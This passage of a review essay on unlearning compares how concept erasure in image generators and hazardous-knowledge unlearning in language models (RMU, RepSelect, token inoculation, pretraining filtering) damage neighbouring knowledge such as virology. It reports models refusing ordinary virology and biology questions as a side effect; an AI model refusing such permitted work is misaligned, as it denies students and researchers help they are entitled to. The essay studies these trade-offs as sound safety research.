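| STEREO | 100.0 | 1.8 | 100.0 | 32.0 |

SEOT removed castles almost completely with hardly any damage to their neighbours, but no method came close to that for dogs.

The neighbours of "dog", however, are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, and all of them are dogs. A model that can't draw a dog can't draw a labrador either. STEREO's neighbour score of 1.8 is therefore roughly what perfect erasure should produce, and ESD's 93.5 means its model can still draw most dogs. The scores don't show this because the classifier treats "dog" and "labrador" as separate labels. If a prompt asks for a dog and the model draws a beagle, the picture can count as a successful erasure.

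Much of the κ for "dog" thus comes from shared content, which would overlap in any generator that represents labradors as dogs. Some of the added targets have the same problem, such as "snake", whose neighbours are all kinds of snake. ESD's result on snakes is one of the paper's best, with an erasure score of 97.9 and a neighbour score of 81.3, but a generator with those scores can still draw cobras and pythons.

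"Horse" is a mixed case. The table shows how much of the horse region each neighbour covers by itself.

| Neighbour | Share of the horse region covered |
|---|---|
| Mare | 78% |
| Pony | 72% |
| Stallion | 66% |
| Donkey | 41% |
| Foal | 38% |
| Zebra | 30% |
| Mule | 22% |

Of the seven neighbours of "horse", four are themselves horses (mares, ponies, stallions and foals). It makes sense to ask a generator to forget horses but keep the other three, which are donkeys, zebras and mules. Together, these three must cover between 41% and 81% of the horse region. Part of that is also shared content, but a generator could in principle keep what it needs to draw a donkey and lose what makes an animal a horse. STEREO's neighbour score of 14.7 for "horse" is an average over all seven, so we can't tell how much of the damage fell on donkeys.

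We could separate necessary from unnecessary damage by training a reference model without the forgotten data. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) does this for image classifiers and counts damage to a retained example only if the reference model would have preserved performance on it. It finds that several unlearning methods fail on examples close to the forgotten ones, even though a retrained model would have handled them. To run the same test on image generators, we would train one without any pictures of horses and check how well it draws donkeys.

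### How much κ depends on the model

For "castle", κ is 0.27 in Stable Diffusion v1.4 but 0.72 in SDXL, a larger and newer generator. Castles and palaces have the same things in common whichever generator draws them, so the two values should be about the same if κ measured only shared content. The gap looks like a difference in how the two generators store these concepts.

But the measurement is too unstable to prove that. Within Stable Diffusion v1.4, κ for "castle" ranges from 0 to 0.39 depending on the layer, and it is 0.77 at an earlier drawing step. The order of concepts by κ changes much less, so κ is better for ranking concepts within one generator than for comparing generators.

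The difference in damage between the two generators doesn't match the difference in κ either. The table compares the results of ESD, the only method the paper tested on both.

| Target | κ, v1.4 | Erasure, v1.4 | Neighbours, v1.4 | κ, SDXL | Erasure, SDXL | Neighbours, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.77 | 66 | 87.4 | 0.65 | 99 | 90.9 |
| Castle | 0.27 | 88 | 83.0 | 0.72 | 91 | 85.0 |
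| Dog | 0.89 | 75 | 93.5 | 0.92 | 77 | 77.1 |

Although κ for "castle" was much higher in SDXL, ESD did slightly better there on both scores. Within SDXL, the neighbour scores fall as κ rises, but three concepts are too few to establish a trend.

On a third generator, FLUX, ESD erased dogs about as well as on the other two, but the neighbour score was only 35.6. It was also low for cats and castles, at 37.8 and 40.5, while pictures of unrelated things kept more than 95% of their accuracy. The paper couldn't estimate κ for FLUX because its substitute measure gave values near 1 even for aeroplanes and teapots. The paper also used different ESD settings on each generator, so we can't attribute these differences to the generators alone.

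### Damage across more kinds of relation

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduced EraseBench, a test with more than 100 concepts. It covers four kinds of relation between an erased concept and its neighbours. The concepts may look alike (cat and tiger), be artists with similar styles (Van Gogh and Cézanne), belong to the same larger category (goldfish and koi), or form a familiar pair (sun and moon).

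EraseBench avoids part of the labrador problem by counting kittens and tabbies as part of the erased concept "cat" and measuring damage on animals such as tigers and cheetahs. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* counts "kitten" as a neighbour to preserve, so if a model could still draw a kitten after "cat" was erased, the same picture would count as a failure in EraseBench and a success in the other test.

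The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concepts that should have survived.

| Eraser | Similar objects | Similar artists | Familiar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| MACE | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| ESD | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| Receler | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |

For concepts in the same larger category, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 66.9% with MACE, 60.1% with AdvUnlearn and 36.7% with Receler.

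The familiar pairs are the most informative, because shared content explains little of the damage to them. A generator doesn't need to be able to draw the sun to draw the moon, but the two words often occur together in captions. UCE reduced accuracy on the erased half of the pairs from 88.3% to about 19% (inferred from its overall score) and lowered accuracy on the other half by only 2.4 points. AdvUnlearn reduced accuracy on the erased half further, to 9.3%, but lowered it on the other half by 24 points. Both methods were applied to the same generator, so much of AdvUnlearn's damage was avoidable unless the last ten points of erasure are exceptionally difficult.

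For similar objects, UCE's advantage is less impressive. It left the erased object recognisable in 41.8% of pictures, compared with 8.7% for AdvUnlearn.

### Editing only what is specific to the unwanted knowledge

*Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the algorithm reduces the damage, which suggests that entanglement isn't the whole explanation. The method first makes the model forget while preserving its performance on loosely related data. It then restores performance on closely related data, using only changes that don't undo the forgetting.

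Language models offer a simple example of avoidable damage. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) computed the change in weights that would make a small Llama model forget that the capital of France is Paris, and compared it with the changes that would make the model forget other sentences. The overlap was 84% for "The capital of Spain is Madrid", although neither fact implies the other, but only 54% for the same fact about Paris in German. The change therefore depended more on the form of the sentence than on the fact.

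This happens because of how training computes a change. For a single token, the change to a weight matrix is the product of two vectors: the activations entering that part of the network (a) and the gradient at its output (g). The overlap between the changes for two facts is therefore

cos(a, a′) × cos(g, g′),

where the primed vectors belong to the second fact. If both pairs of vectors have an overlap of 0.9, because most of their content is general information such as "the answer is a capital city", then the changes overlap by 0.81. Forgetting one fact will then damage the other.

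CIR removes these general parts before it computes the change. It finds the directions along which the activations and gradients vary most across the text to be forgotten, then projects out 24 of them from the activations and 36 from the gradients. This assumes that a direction common to many facts isn't specific to any of them.

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on hazardous biology and hacking questions with Llama 3.1 8B and stopped training once the loss on ordinary Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Within that limit, none of the older methods lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by more than one point, while CIR lowered it much further.

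*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) extends this idea by shrinking up to 512 of the most prominent directions instead of deleting a few of them. It shrinks the strongest directions the most. The table shows the average per-token probability that a model gave to unwanted answers after unlearning. For every method, unlearning stopped at the same amount of change on ordinary Wikipedia text.

| Method | Llama, biology | Qwen, biology | Llama, animal cruelty | Qwen, animal cruelty |
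|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.156 | 0.128 |
| RepSelect | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.090 |
| GradDiff | 0.144 | 0.055 | 0.154 | 0.099 |
| NPO | 0.136 | 0.060 | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| RMU | 0.159 | 0.067 | 0.135 | 0.034 |
| SimNPO | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.156 | 0.126 |
| UNDIAL | 0.140 | 0.067 | 0.156 | 0.117 |

On biology, RepSelect made the model forget far more than any other method did for the same damage. Without its shrinking step, it could no longer make the model forget within the damage limit. The model and the limit were the same in both cases, so the older methods must have caused damage that wasn't necessary for this amount of forgetting.

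RepSelect had no such advantage in removing the tendency to give cruel answers about animals. Sondej and Yang had expected something like this, because a tendency can appear in many kinds of text, so the directions that carry it may be among the common ones the method protects.

The size of the advantage on biology also depends on the test. The researchers chose the settings in the table to make the forgetting hard to reverse, rather than as strong as possible at first. When they used settings chosen for another purpose and measured accuracy on the biology questions, SimNPO reduced Llama's score from 49.5% to 8.4% and RepSelect reduced it to zero.

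Sondej and colleagues also examined what the prominent directions contain. In one layer of Llama, the top 50 directions in the hazardous text accounted for 36.4% of the variance in ordinary biology text. Some corresponded to words such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", while less prominent directions responded to particular virus strains and laboratory techniques. About 33% to 41% of the change made by older methods fell within the top 50, compared with 6% for RepSelect. (These shares leave out any change outside the leading directions that the researchers analysed.)

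The top directions vary about four times as much in the hazardous text as in ordinary biology text, so the researchers' conclusion that they aren't specific to the hazardous text is only partly true. These directions seem to represent virology in general, and RepSelect largely leaves them alone. It therefore avoids some damage by removing less. The model loses particular facts but can keep general knowledge of viruses.

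That may be what a developer wants, but it is easier than removing a whole field. The biology experiment used 567 short sentences paraphrasing 189 facts. The damage limit also applied to general Wikipedia text, not to subjects close to the hazardous facts. Accuracy on a broad exam stayed within 1 to 2% of the original, but an average can hide the loss of one subject, as it did with virology in Li and colleagues' model.

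Wybitul and colleagues reduced the damage by changing the model, and Sondej and colleagues reduced it by changing the algorithm. Shared directions do the most harm when an algorithm edits them, so either change may prevent the same loss. The total damage therefore can't be split into one part caused by the model and another caused by the algorithm. Running RepSelect on the six Wikipedia models would show how much of the fourfold difference remains with a more selective algorithm.

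## What is lost when hazardous knowledge is unlearned?

The hazardous biology and hacking questions in many of these experiments come from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark that Li and colleagues released in 2024. They deliberately left out the most dangerous knowledge, so the questions cover less dangerous material. When a model also forgets ordinary virology, it is therefore hard to tell whether unlearning has damaged the model or achieved what counts as success on the benchmark.

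### What the questions stand in for

The version that Li and colleagues published has 3,668 four-option questions, of which 1,273 are about biology, 1,987 about hacking and 408 about chemistry. A public test of the most hazardous knowledge would help attackers, so the experts who wrote the questions asked about earlier steps towards it, closely related topics and components of it. They preferred knowledge that mainly serves attackers and mostly avoided defensive knowledge such as laboratory safety rules, because a model that forgot those rules would be less useful to honest scientists.

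A method that erased only the most dangerous facts would barely change a model's WMDP score, so it would appear to have failed. To do well on the benchmark, a method has to remove less dangerous knowledge as well.

Li and colleagues checked the proxy with 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B's scores on these and on the public questions were similar before unlearning, and similar again after it. So unlearning the surrounding knowledge also removed the sensitive knowledge, at least as far as such questions can measure it. The check doesn't show whether a method could have removed the sensitive knowledge alone.

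### How RMU makes a model forget

Their unlearning method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), works on the activations at one layer. For each token, let a be the original model's activation and a′ the edited model's. Training minimises

forget loss + α · retain loss, where

- the forget loss is the average of ‖a′ − c·u‖² over the forget text, and
- the retain loss is the average of ‖a′ − a‖² over the retain text.

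Here u is a random vector of length 1, fixed throughout training, and c sets how far the activations should move along u. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text towards c·u, and the second keeps activations on other text near their original values. For Zephyr, the researchers used layer 7, with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200.

An earlier version of the method pushed activations towards those of a novice in the subject. The researchers later found that this direction didn't matter. The method worked because it made the activations too large for later layers to process properly.

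A simplified calculation suggests why the damage might be uneven. Suppose the model can't distinguish a certain kind of passage in the forget text from the same kind in the retain text, and that it is r times as common in the retain text. The total loss is then smallest when

a′ = (c·u + αr·a) / (1 + αr).

If the retain text contains no such passages, r is 0 and the activation moves to c·u. If they are equally common in both, r is 1 and the activation moves less than a thousandth of the way. Even at r = 0.01, it moves only 8% of the way. The retain set therefore almost completely protects the kinds of passages it contains and leaves the rest unprotected. In practice, the boundary between protected and unprotected passages will be less sharp, because the same weights have to serve every passage.

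### The damage in 2024

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three chat models. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after. The last five rows come from MMLU, a general exam with 57 subjects.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| Hazardous hacking | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
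| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

In all three models, accuracy fell far more in the subjects closest to the hazardous material than in the broader subjects around them. Zephyr's sharp drop in virology accuracy lowers its overall MMLU average by about 0.3 points, because virology makes up only 166 of the benchmark's 14,042 questions.

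The researchers blame the loss on their general Wikipedia retain set. But they had chosen it over the harmless biology and computing text they had also collected because RMU worked better when the retain text was quite different from the forget text. With similar text, the model tended to relearn what it was supposed to forget. This also follows from the formula above, since text that protects ordinary virology also protects any hazardous virology that the model represents in the same way. A more specific retain set would therefore help only a method that can separate the two.

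Removing harmless subjects also damaged related ones. When the researchers used RMU to remove international and professional law from Zephyr, accuracy on jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing physics lowered accuracy on the neighbouring mathematics subjects by only 5.4 points, and removing economics lowered accuracy on econometrics by 4.4.

### Is a lower virology score damage?

A virology exam may contain some of the facts that the method was supposed to remove. If so, part of the drop is a success. We can estimate how much of the exam would have to consist of such facts to explain the whole drop. Suppose a share h of the questions depends on them, that the model was equally accurate on all questions, and that it can only guess once the facts are gone. If accuracy was b before and is a after, then

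a = (1 − h)·b + h·25%, so h = (b − a) / (b − 25%).

For Zephyr, h is 97% for virology, 50% for computer security and 11% for college biology. Much of Zephyr's loss in virology must be damage, because it isn't plausible that nearly every question in an introductory virology exam depends on hazardous knowledge. The 50% for computer security is more plausible, because an exam on defending computers has to cover how people attack them.

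Comparing the models supports this. Mixtral lost 82% of its above-chance accuracy on hazardous biology, close to Zephyr's 84%, but only 63% on virology. Both models were tested on the same virology exam, so its content can't explain the difference. The cause could be the model or the RMU settings, which the researchers tuned separately for each. Because the exam has only 166 questions, chance could also explain some of the difference.

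Another possibility is that the virology facts are still in the model. Barez and colleagues describe a finding that much of RMU's effect comes from noise added when the model detects a harmful context, rather than from removing knowledge. *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, a LessWrong forum post, takes the same view. If so, the virology loss occurs largely because the model detects the vocabulary of hazardous biology in an ordinary question, and the resulting noise prevents it from using what it knows.

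The original experiments don't settle whether unlearning removes hazardous knowledge or only makes it inaccessible. A linear probe trained on the edited models' activations answered WMDP questions only slightly better than chance, but the added noise might prevent a linear probe, as well as later layers, from using knowledge that is still there. Further training on the hacking text restored a similar model's accuracy on the hacking questions, but that text contains the knowledge, so the model may have learned it again.

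### Protecting the directions that benign questions use

Newer methods try to protect the closest subjects explicitly. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, first runs harmless questions from sensitive fields through a model and finds the main directions in which their activations vary. If V is a matrix whose columns are those directions, each at length 1 and perpendicular to the others, the method replaces any weight change ΔW with

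ΔW(I − VVᵀ).

If an activation h lies entirely within these directions, VVᵀh = h, so the change does not affect it. Ronchetti kept enough directions to cover 95% of the variance in the harmless activations. In the edited layers, this took only 8% of the dimensions on average.

That leaves many directions open to edits, but the hazardous knowledge may not lie in them. The projection preserves everything that uses the protected directions, including hazardous knowledge, so the edits can remove only what the two kinds of question don't share.

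Ronchetti used ConceptGuard to measure what survived. This collection has 2,595 pairs, each matching a hazardous request with a harmless one from the same field, and Ronchetti kept 519 pairs for testing. The table shows results for a version that trains the model to predict hacking text badly while applying the projection. The first two result columns give accuracy, and the others give the share of requests the model answered instead of refusing.

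| Model | Hazardous hacking | All of MMLU | Hazardous requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 | 30.6 → 23.3 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 | 22.5 → 3.9 | 100 → 100 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 | 98.8 → 99.6 | 100 → 100 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 | 78.0 → 66.9 | 99.6 → 99.8 |

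The last column counts any answer as a success, even a wrong one, so the perfect preservation it appears to show could include wrong answers. On Qwen, a control without the projection also lost nothing on this measure. Ronchetti argues that the control had disrupted the model's handling of harmless examples, so the measure can miss the kind of damage that the method is meant to prevent.

The first column shows that three of the four models lost almost none of their knowledge of hacking. Qwen became much more likely to refuse, and Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusals they had already learned. SmolLM, which had hardly ever refused anything, did not become more likely to refuse.

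Granite's above-chance accuracy fell by 77% on hacking and 73% on MMLU, so the forgetting wasn't selective. When Ronchetti protected 99% of the variance instead of 95%, Granite's MMLU accuracy was 11 points higher, at 43.3%, but its accuracy on hacking was also 5 points higher. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method can separate hazardous knowledge from related knowledge. It also doesn't compare the method with RMU.

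*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) does make that comparison. Its method, which also relies on a projection, reduced two models' accuracy on both sets of hazardous questions more than RMU did, and left their MMLU accuracy slightly higher. But the paper measures the knowledge that remained by average accuracy across MMLU questions, so we can't tell how much virology the models kept.

### Marking hazardous text instead of deleting it

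Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, abandon the attempt to remove the knowledge. In July 2026 they introduced *token inoculation*, which ties hazardous answers to a special marker that ordinary users never receive. It has two stages:

1. The model continues its original kind of training on biology papers, with the marker inserted before each sentence that a scoring rule judges hazardous.
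2. The model then learns to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse the same questions when it is absent.

They measured neighbouring knowledge with the virology and biology questions in MMLU. Unlike Ronchetti, they checked whether the answers were correct. They also tested each model with the marker supplied, which can distinguish a refusal from lost knowledge. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B, in per cent.

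| Subject | Original, correct | No marker, correct | No marker, refused | With marker, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 79.2 | 10.1 | 86.3 | 80.4 |
| Virology | 53.6 | 45.2 | 25.3 | 53.6 |
| General biology | 89.6 | 66.4 | 20.4 | 84.9 |
| Subjects outside science | 79.4 | 89.2 | 0.1 | 89.1 |

The marker restored virology performance completely, so the knowledge was still in the model and the loss came from refusal. Most of the loss in general biology also came from refusal, but about 5 points remained with the marker. Two other models, from the Llama and Phi families, showed much the same pattern.

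The drop in accuracy understates the method's effect on virology. The model refused a quarter of the virology questions, but its accuracy fell by only 8 points because it would have got many of those questions wrong anyway. It refused a smaller share of the general biology questions, yet accuracy there fell by 23 points because it would otherwise have answered most of them correctly. The gain outside science probably came from practice with multiple-choice questions during training, and an average over all three harmless subjects would hide part of the loss in biology.

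Lee and colleagues also compared methods on questions without answer options. Another language model graded the answers, and three models judged whether each response contained details that could help someone cause biological harm. The third column of results in the table gives the share of responses that at least one judge flagged.

| Method | Hazardous, correct | Hazardous, refused | Hazardous, flagged | Virology, correct | Virology, refused |
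|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 0.5 | 45.0 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| Token inoculation | 5.3 | 87.9 | 6.9 | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| Refusal training only | 2.0 | 94.7 | 3.5 | 21.7 | 48.2 |
| RMU | 8.4 | 0.4 | 13.8 | 24.7 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 0.0 | 16.9 | 5.4 | 0.0 |

After training with RMU or NPO, another unlearning method, the model rarely refused. It gave wrong answers instead, and some of these still contained useful details. A wrong answer may also be worse than a refusal for someone studying virology, who may not notice the error. The comparison somewhat favours token inoculation, because the researchers retrained it for this format but tested RMU and NPO as they were. They also ran each method only once.

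The model in the refusal training row learned from the same refusals but without the marked hazardous answers, so the comparison shows what those answers contributed. It refused many more ordinary virology questions than the model trained with them. Lee and colleagues conclude that a model needs to know the hazardous material to recognise where it ends.

To test this, the researchers varied how many of the marked answers were correct, from 30% to 100%. They measured selectivity as 1 minus the ratio of the refusal rate on harmless questions to the refusal rate on hazardous ones. Across 24 runs, models that had kept more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a correlation of 0.54. In a second experiment with longer answers and 15 runs, selectivity correlated at 0.52 with the share of marked answers that were correct. The second result is better evidence of cause and effect because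 the researchers set that share themselves, although both correlations leave much of the variation unexplained.

### Can a method separate facts in the same passage?

Most unlearning methods treat a whole document as knowledge to forget or keep, but a paper on a dangerous virus also contains ordinary medical knowledge. Token inoculation is unusual because it distinguishes between neighbouring sentences.

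Lee and colleagues collected sentences with words typical of laboratory manipulation and others with words typical of clinical medicine. They turned each sentence into a vector and drew a line from the clinical average to the laboratory average. The method marks any sentence whose vector points far enough in that direction. The setting they chose marked 40.5% of the sentences in the biology papers. Marking far more reduced accuracy on virology, while more hazardous answers remained available when far fewer were marked.

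One example is an 18-sentence passage about the virus that causes glandular fever. The rule marks seven sentences and leaves most of the clinical ones unmarked. One of the marked sentences, about which immune cells keep the infection under control, is ordinary immunology. The rule separates sentences by writing style, which only roughly matches the difference between hazardous and harmless facts.

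The researchers used separate exams and didn't test the model on facts from the same passage, such as a marked sentence and the unmarked one next to it. Their results therefore don't establish that the model can keep one fact while withholding a neighbouring one. A same-passage test would need experts to label individual facts, and those labels would avoid the problem with the virology exam by specifying in advance which answers the model should lose.

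### Remove the knowledge or restrict who can use it?

Dual-use knowledge can serve both harmful and beneficial purposes, and there are two positions on what to do about it. The first is that some hazardous knowledge is separate enough from useful knowledge to remove. Li and colleagues give the history of bioweapons programmes as an example. They think a model could lose this history without becoming much worse at general biology or at helping to develop countermeasures. If so, heavy damage to a model's ability in virology comes from a flaw in the method or the model, and better research could reduce it.

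The second position is that the same knowledge often has both harmful and beneficial uses, so no method can remove one and keep the other. Li and colleagues accept this for most of cybersecurity, since defenders need to understand attacks. They also chose not to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the benefits would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities. When Lee and colleagues extended token inoculation to hacking, they had to add training text on harmless computer security to prevent excessive refusals, a step they hadn't needed for biology.

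Barez and colleagues add that whether a piece of knowledge is dangerous can depend on who has it. The details of a software flaw that help a security team fix it also help a criminal exploit it. The researchers also warn that a model without this knowledge may fail to recognise similar flaws, including in its own work. They argue that managing such knowledge requires controlling access to it.

Li and colleagues propose doing this through structured access. The public gets the unlearned model, while approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, can use the original. The developer then has to verify who its customers are and what they intend to do. Token inoculation could serve the same purpose with a single model if the developer supplied the marker only for approved users. Typing the marker into a question doesn't unlock the answers. In the test on Qwen, it made refusals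 slightly more common.

The two positions are compatible if they apply to different facts. We can't use WMDP or MMLU scores to determine which position fits which facts, because WMDP tests knowledge close to the hazard and MMLU tests whole subjects. I find the first position plausible for parts of biology and weak for hacking, but I base this more on the expert judgement of Li and colleagues than on any experiment described here.

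Access control limits the collateral damage to people without approval, such as a student whose ordinary virology question is refused. It also works only while the developer controls the model. Anyone who has the weights can insert the marker or retrain an unlearned model, and Lee and colleagues explicitly exclude such attackers. A developer who wants to publish a model's weights therefore has a stronger reason to keep the hazardous text out of the training data.

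## What does a model lose if it never sees the hazardous text?

A model trained without the hazardous text also gives researchers a reference for judging unlearning, like the retrained image classifiers in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*. It never had the hazardous knowledge, so no removal method can have harmed it. If it does worse on ordinary virology than a model trained on all the data, the cause must be the missing text or chance differences between training runs.

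Suppose someone trained another Zephyr-7B without the hazardous papers, and it scored 45% on introductory virology. The original scored 52.4%, and the version that Li and colleagues unlearned with RMU scored 25.9%. We could then split the loss of 26.5 points:

52.4 − 25.9 = (52.4 − 45) + (45 − 25.9) = 7.4 + 19.1.

The 19.1 points would be avoidable, at least by retraining, because the new Zephyr would lack the hazardous knowledge without losing those points. This split is valid only if both models do equally badly on hazardous questions. Some of the other 7.4 points may also be avoidable. The filter may have removed harmless virology along with the hazardous papers, and a more careful filter might then have produced a model that did just as badly on hazardous questions but lost fewer points. A reference model therefore gives an upper limit on the necessary loss.

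### Training without the hazardous papers

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained a family of language models that differ mainly in which documents a filter removed. Each has 6.9 billion parameters and read 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included many more scientific papers and exam-style questions. The filter has two stages:

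1. A blocklist flags every document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms. Another language model had extracted these terms from WMDP's collection of hazardous biology papers.
2. A small classifier reads the flagged documents and releases those it rates as harmless.

The strong filter skips the classifier and discards everything the blocklist flags, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training data. The weak filter does the same for the main data but uses both the blocklist and the classifier on the last 50 billion tokens. A third filter, called "light" here, uses both stages throughout and removed only 0.94% of the main documents.

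O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model doesn't see the options, and the researchers calculate which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

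The table gives accuracy in per cent, taken from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page where the non-profit research group EleutherAI released the models. HellaSwag tests common sense about everyday situations. Circuit breaking, in the last two rows, is a method for suppressing knowledge after training.

| Model | Hazardous, options shown | Hazardous, options hidden | All of MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
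| No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 55.8 |
| Light filter | 38.0 | 29.4 | 44.1 | 55.3 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 55.8 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| No filter, then circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 | 43.6 | 50.5 |
| Strong filter, then circuit breaking | 25.0 | 26.1 | 39.5 | 48.0 |

The models trained with the weak and strong filters scored at about chance when the answer options were hidden, but kept at least half of the unfiltered model's above-chance accuracy when the options were shown. Some hazardous documents may have slipped through the filters, or the models may know enough general biology to eliminate some wrong answers. They may also guess well for reasons unrelated to biology. When O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately falsified versions of the hazardous papers to the training data, scores on the hazardous questions often rose, which is hard to explain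 as the result of learning true facts.

Filtering did little harm to general knowledge. MMLU fell by 0.1 points with the weak filter and 1.7 with the strong one, but the researchers trained only one model per setting, so chance could account for part of the difference. The average score on four general tests rose from 56.1% to 57.9% with the weak filter, but nearly all of that gain comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model's LAMBADA score dropped by 16 points during the last stage of training, so a change of a few points on that test is weak evidence about the effect of filtering.

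### The missing virology score

O'Brien and colleagues tested benign biology knowledge with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, and also measured accuracy on the 53 subjects outside biology. They describe the effect of filtering on all their general tests as minor. If that is right, a model can train without a large amount of text about viruses and still learn school biology about as well as a model trained with it.

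They left virology and medical genetics out of both groups because these subjects overlap heavily with the topics in WMDP. This makes sense if the aim is to show that clearly harmless knowledge survives. But Li and colleagues found the worst damage in virology, so we can't tell from these results how much of that damage a reference model would have avoided.

A loss in two such small subjects would barely change the overall MMLU score, so that score can't rule one out. The models are public, so another researcher could test them on the virology exam.

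### What unlearning adds to the loss

The comparison is possible, however, for abilities further from biology. Circuit breaking, like RMU, changes a model's activations on hazardous text while trying to preserve them on other text. Applied to the unfiltered model, it reduced hazardous accuracy to 29.3%, averaged over the two versions of the test, close to the strong filter's 29.9%. But it also lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by 5 points, while the strong filter did not lower it at all. A model can evidently score this low on hazardous biology without getting worse at common sense, so the 5-point drop was avoidable.

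A variant of circuit breaking supports this. It also disturbs the model's activations during training to draw out the unwanted knowledge, then trains against the result. This lowered average accuracy on hazardous knowledge further, to 25.9%, and reduced the model's HellaSwag score by less than 1 point.

In the last row of the table, the researchers applied circuit breaking to a model trained without most of the hazardous text. MMLU fell by nearly 4 points and HellaSwag by nearly 8, both more than in the unfiltered model. If the side effects came from losing hazardous knowledge, these drops should have been smaller, because the filtered model had less of that knowledge to lose. MMLU's four biology-related subjects can't explain its drop, since even a fall from 50% to guessing on all four would lower the average by only about 1.3 points. Most of the damage must therefore come from the way circuit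 breaking changes the model.

### What developers have published

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar experiment in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (August 2025). They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on all the data and one on data from which a classifier had removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. They found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or harmless chemistry and biology.

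That result holds for one setting of the filter. When Chen and colleagues made the filter more aggressive, performance fell mainly in chemistry and biology, as we would expect if those subjects share content with the hazardous text. But an over-broad filter would produce the same pattern, because harmless chemistry and biology texts are the most likely to be misclassified as hazardous.

OpenAI has revealed less. In documentation for an open-weights model, quoted by Fortune (2025), the company says it filtered harmful content from the training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large developers "don't really tell you anything" about such work. Outsiders can't use a company's model as a reference if they don't know what was removed and have no unfiltered version to compare it with.

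### Masking compared with filtering

Shilov and colleagues separately measured the effect on subjects close to the removed one, which neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues did. They worked on a smaller scale, training models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. Their weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, and their strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. They compared both filters with selective gradient masking, which confines biology to a small part of the network that they then delete. They tested how well each model predicted held-out articles, and the table compares the results with those of a model trained on the unfiltered data.

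| Training | Biology | Adjacent topics | Unrelated topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | Worse | Worse | Better |
| Strict filter | Worse than with the weak filter | Worst | Better |
| Masking | Worst | Between the two filters | Slightly worse |

The first row is the clearest evidence here that missing text itself causes a loss. The model with the weak filter was trained on every article on medicine, chemistry and earth science in its data, and no removal method was applied to it. It still predicted those topics less well than a model also trained on biology articles. The unfiltered model had learned things from biology articles that help with medicine. The filtered model wasn't weaker in general, since it did better on unrelated topics. Shilov and colleagues had kept the length of training the same, so it spent more of its training on other articles.

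Masking removed more biology than the weak filter, which leaves out the biology articles, because articles on medicine and chemistry also contain biology. A model trained with the weak filter learns biology from those articles, whereas masking steers much of it into the part of the model that will be deleted. Masking also removed more biology than the strict filter while keeping more of the adjacent topics, so some of the strict filter's damage was avoidable.

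Masking and the weak filter are harder to compare, because masking removed more biology knowledge but also did more damage to the adjacent topics. Shilov and colleagues therefore compared the models at different points in training. Whenever two models predicted the adjacent topics equally well, the masked one was worse at biology, though it had needed more computation to reach that level on the adjacent topics.

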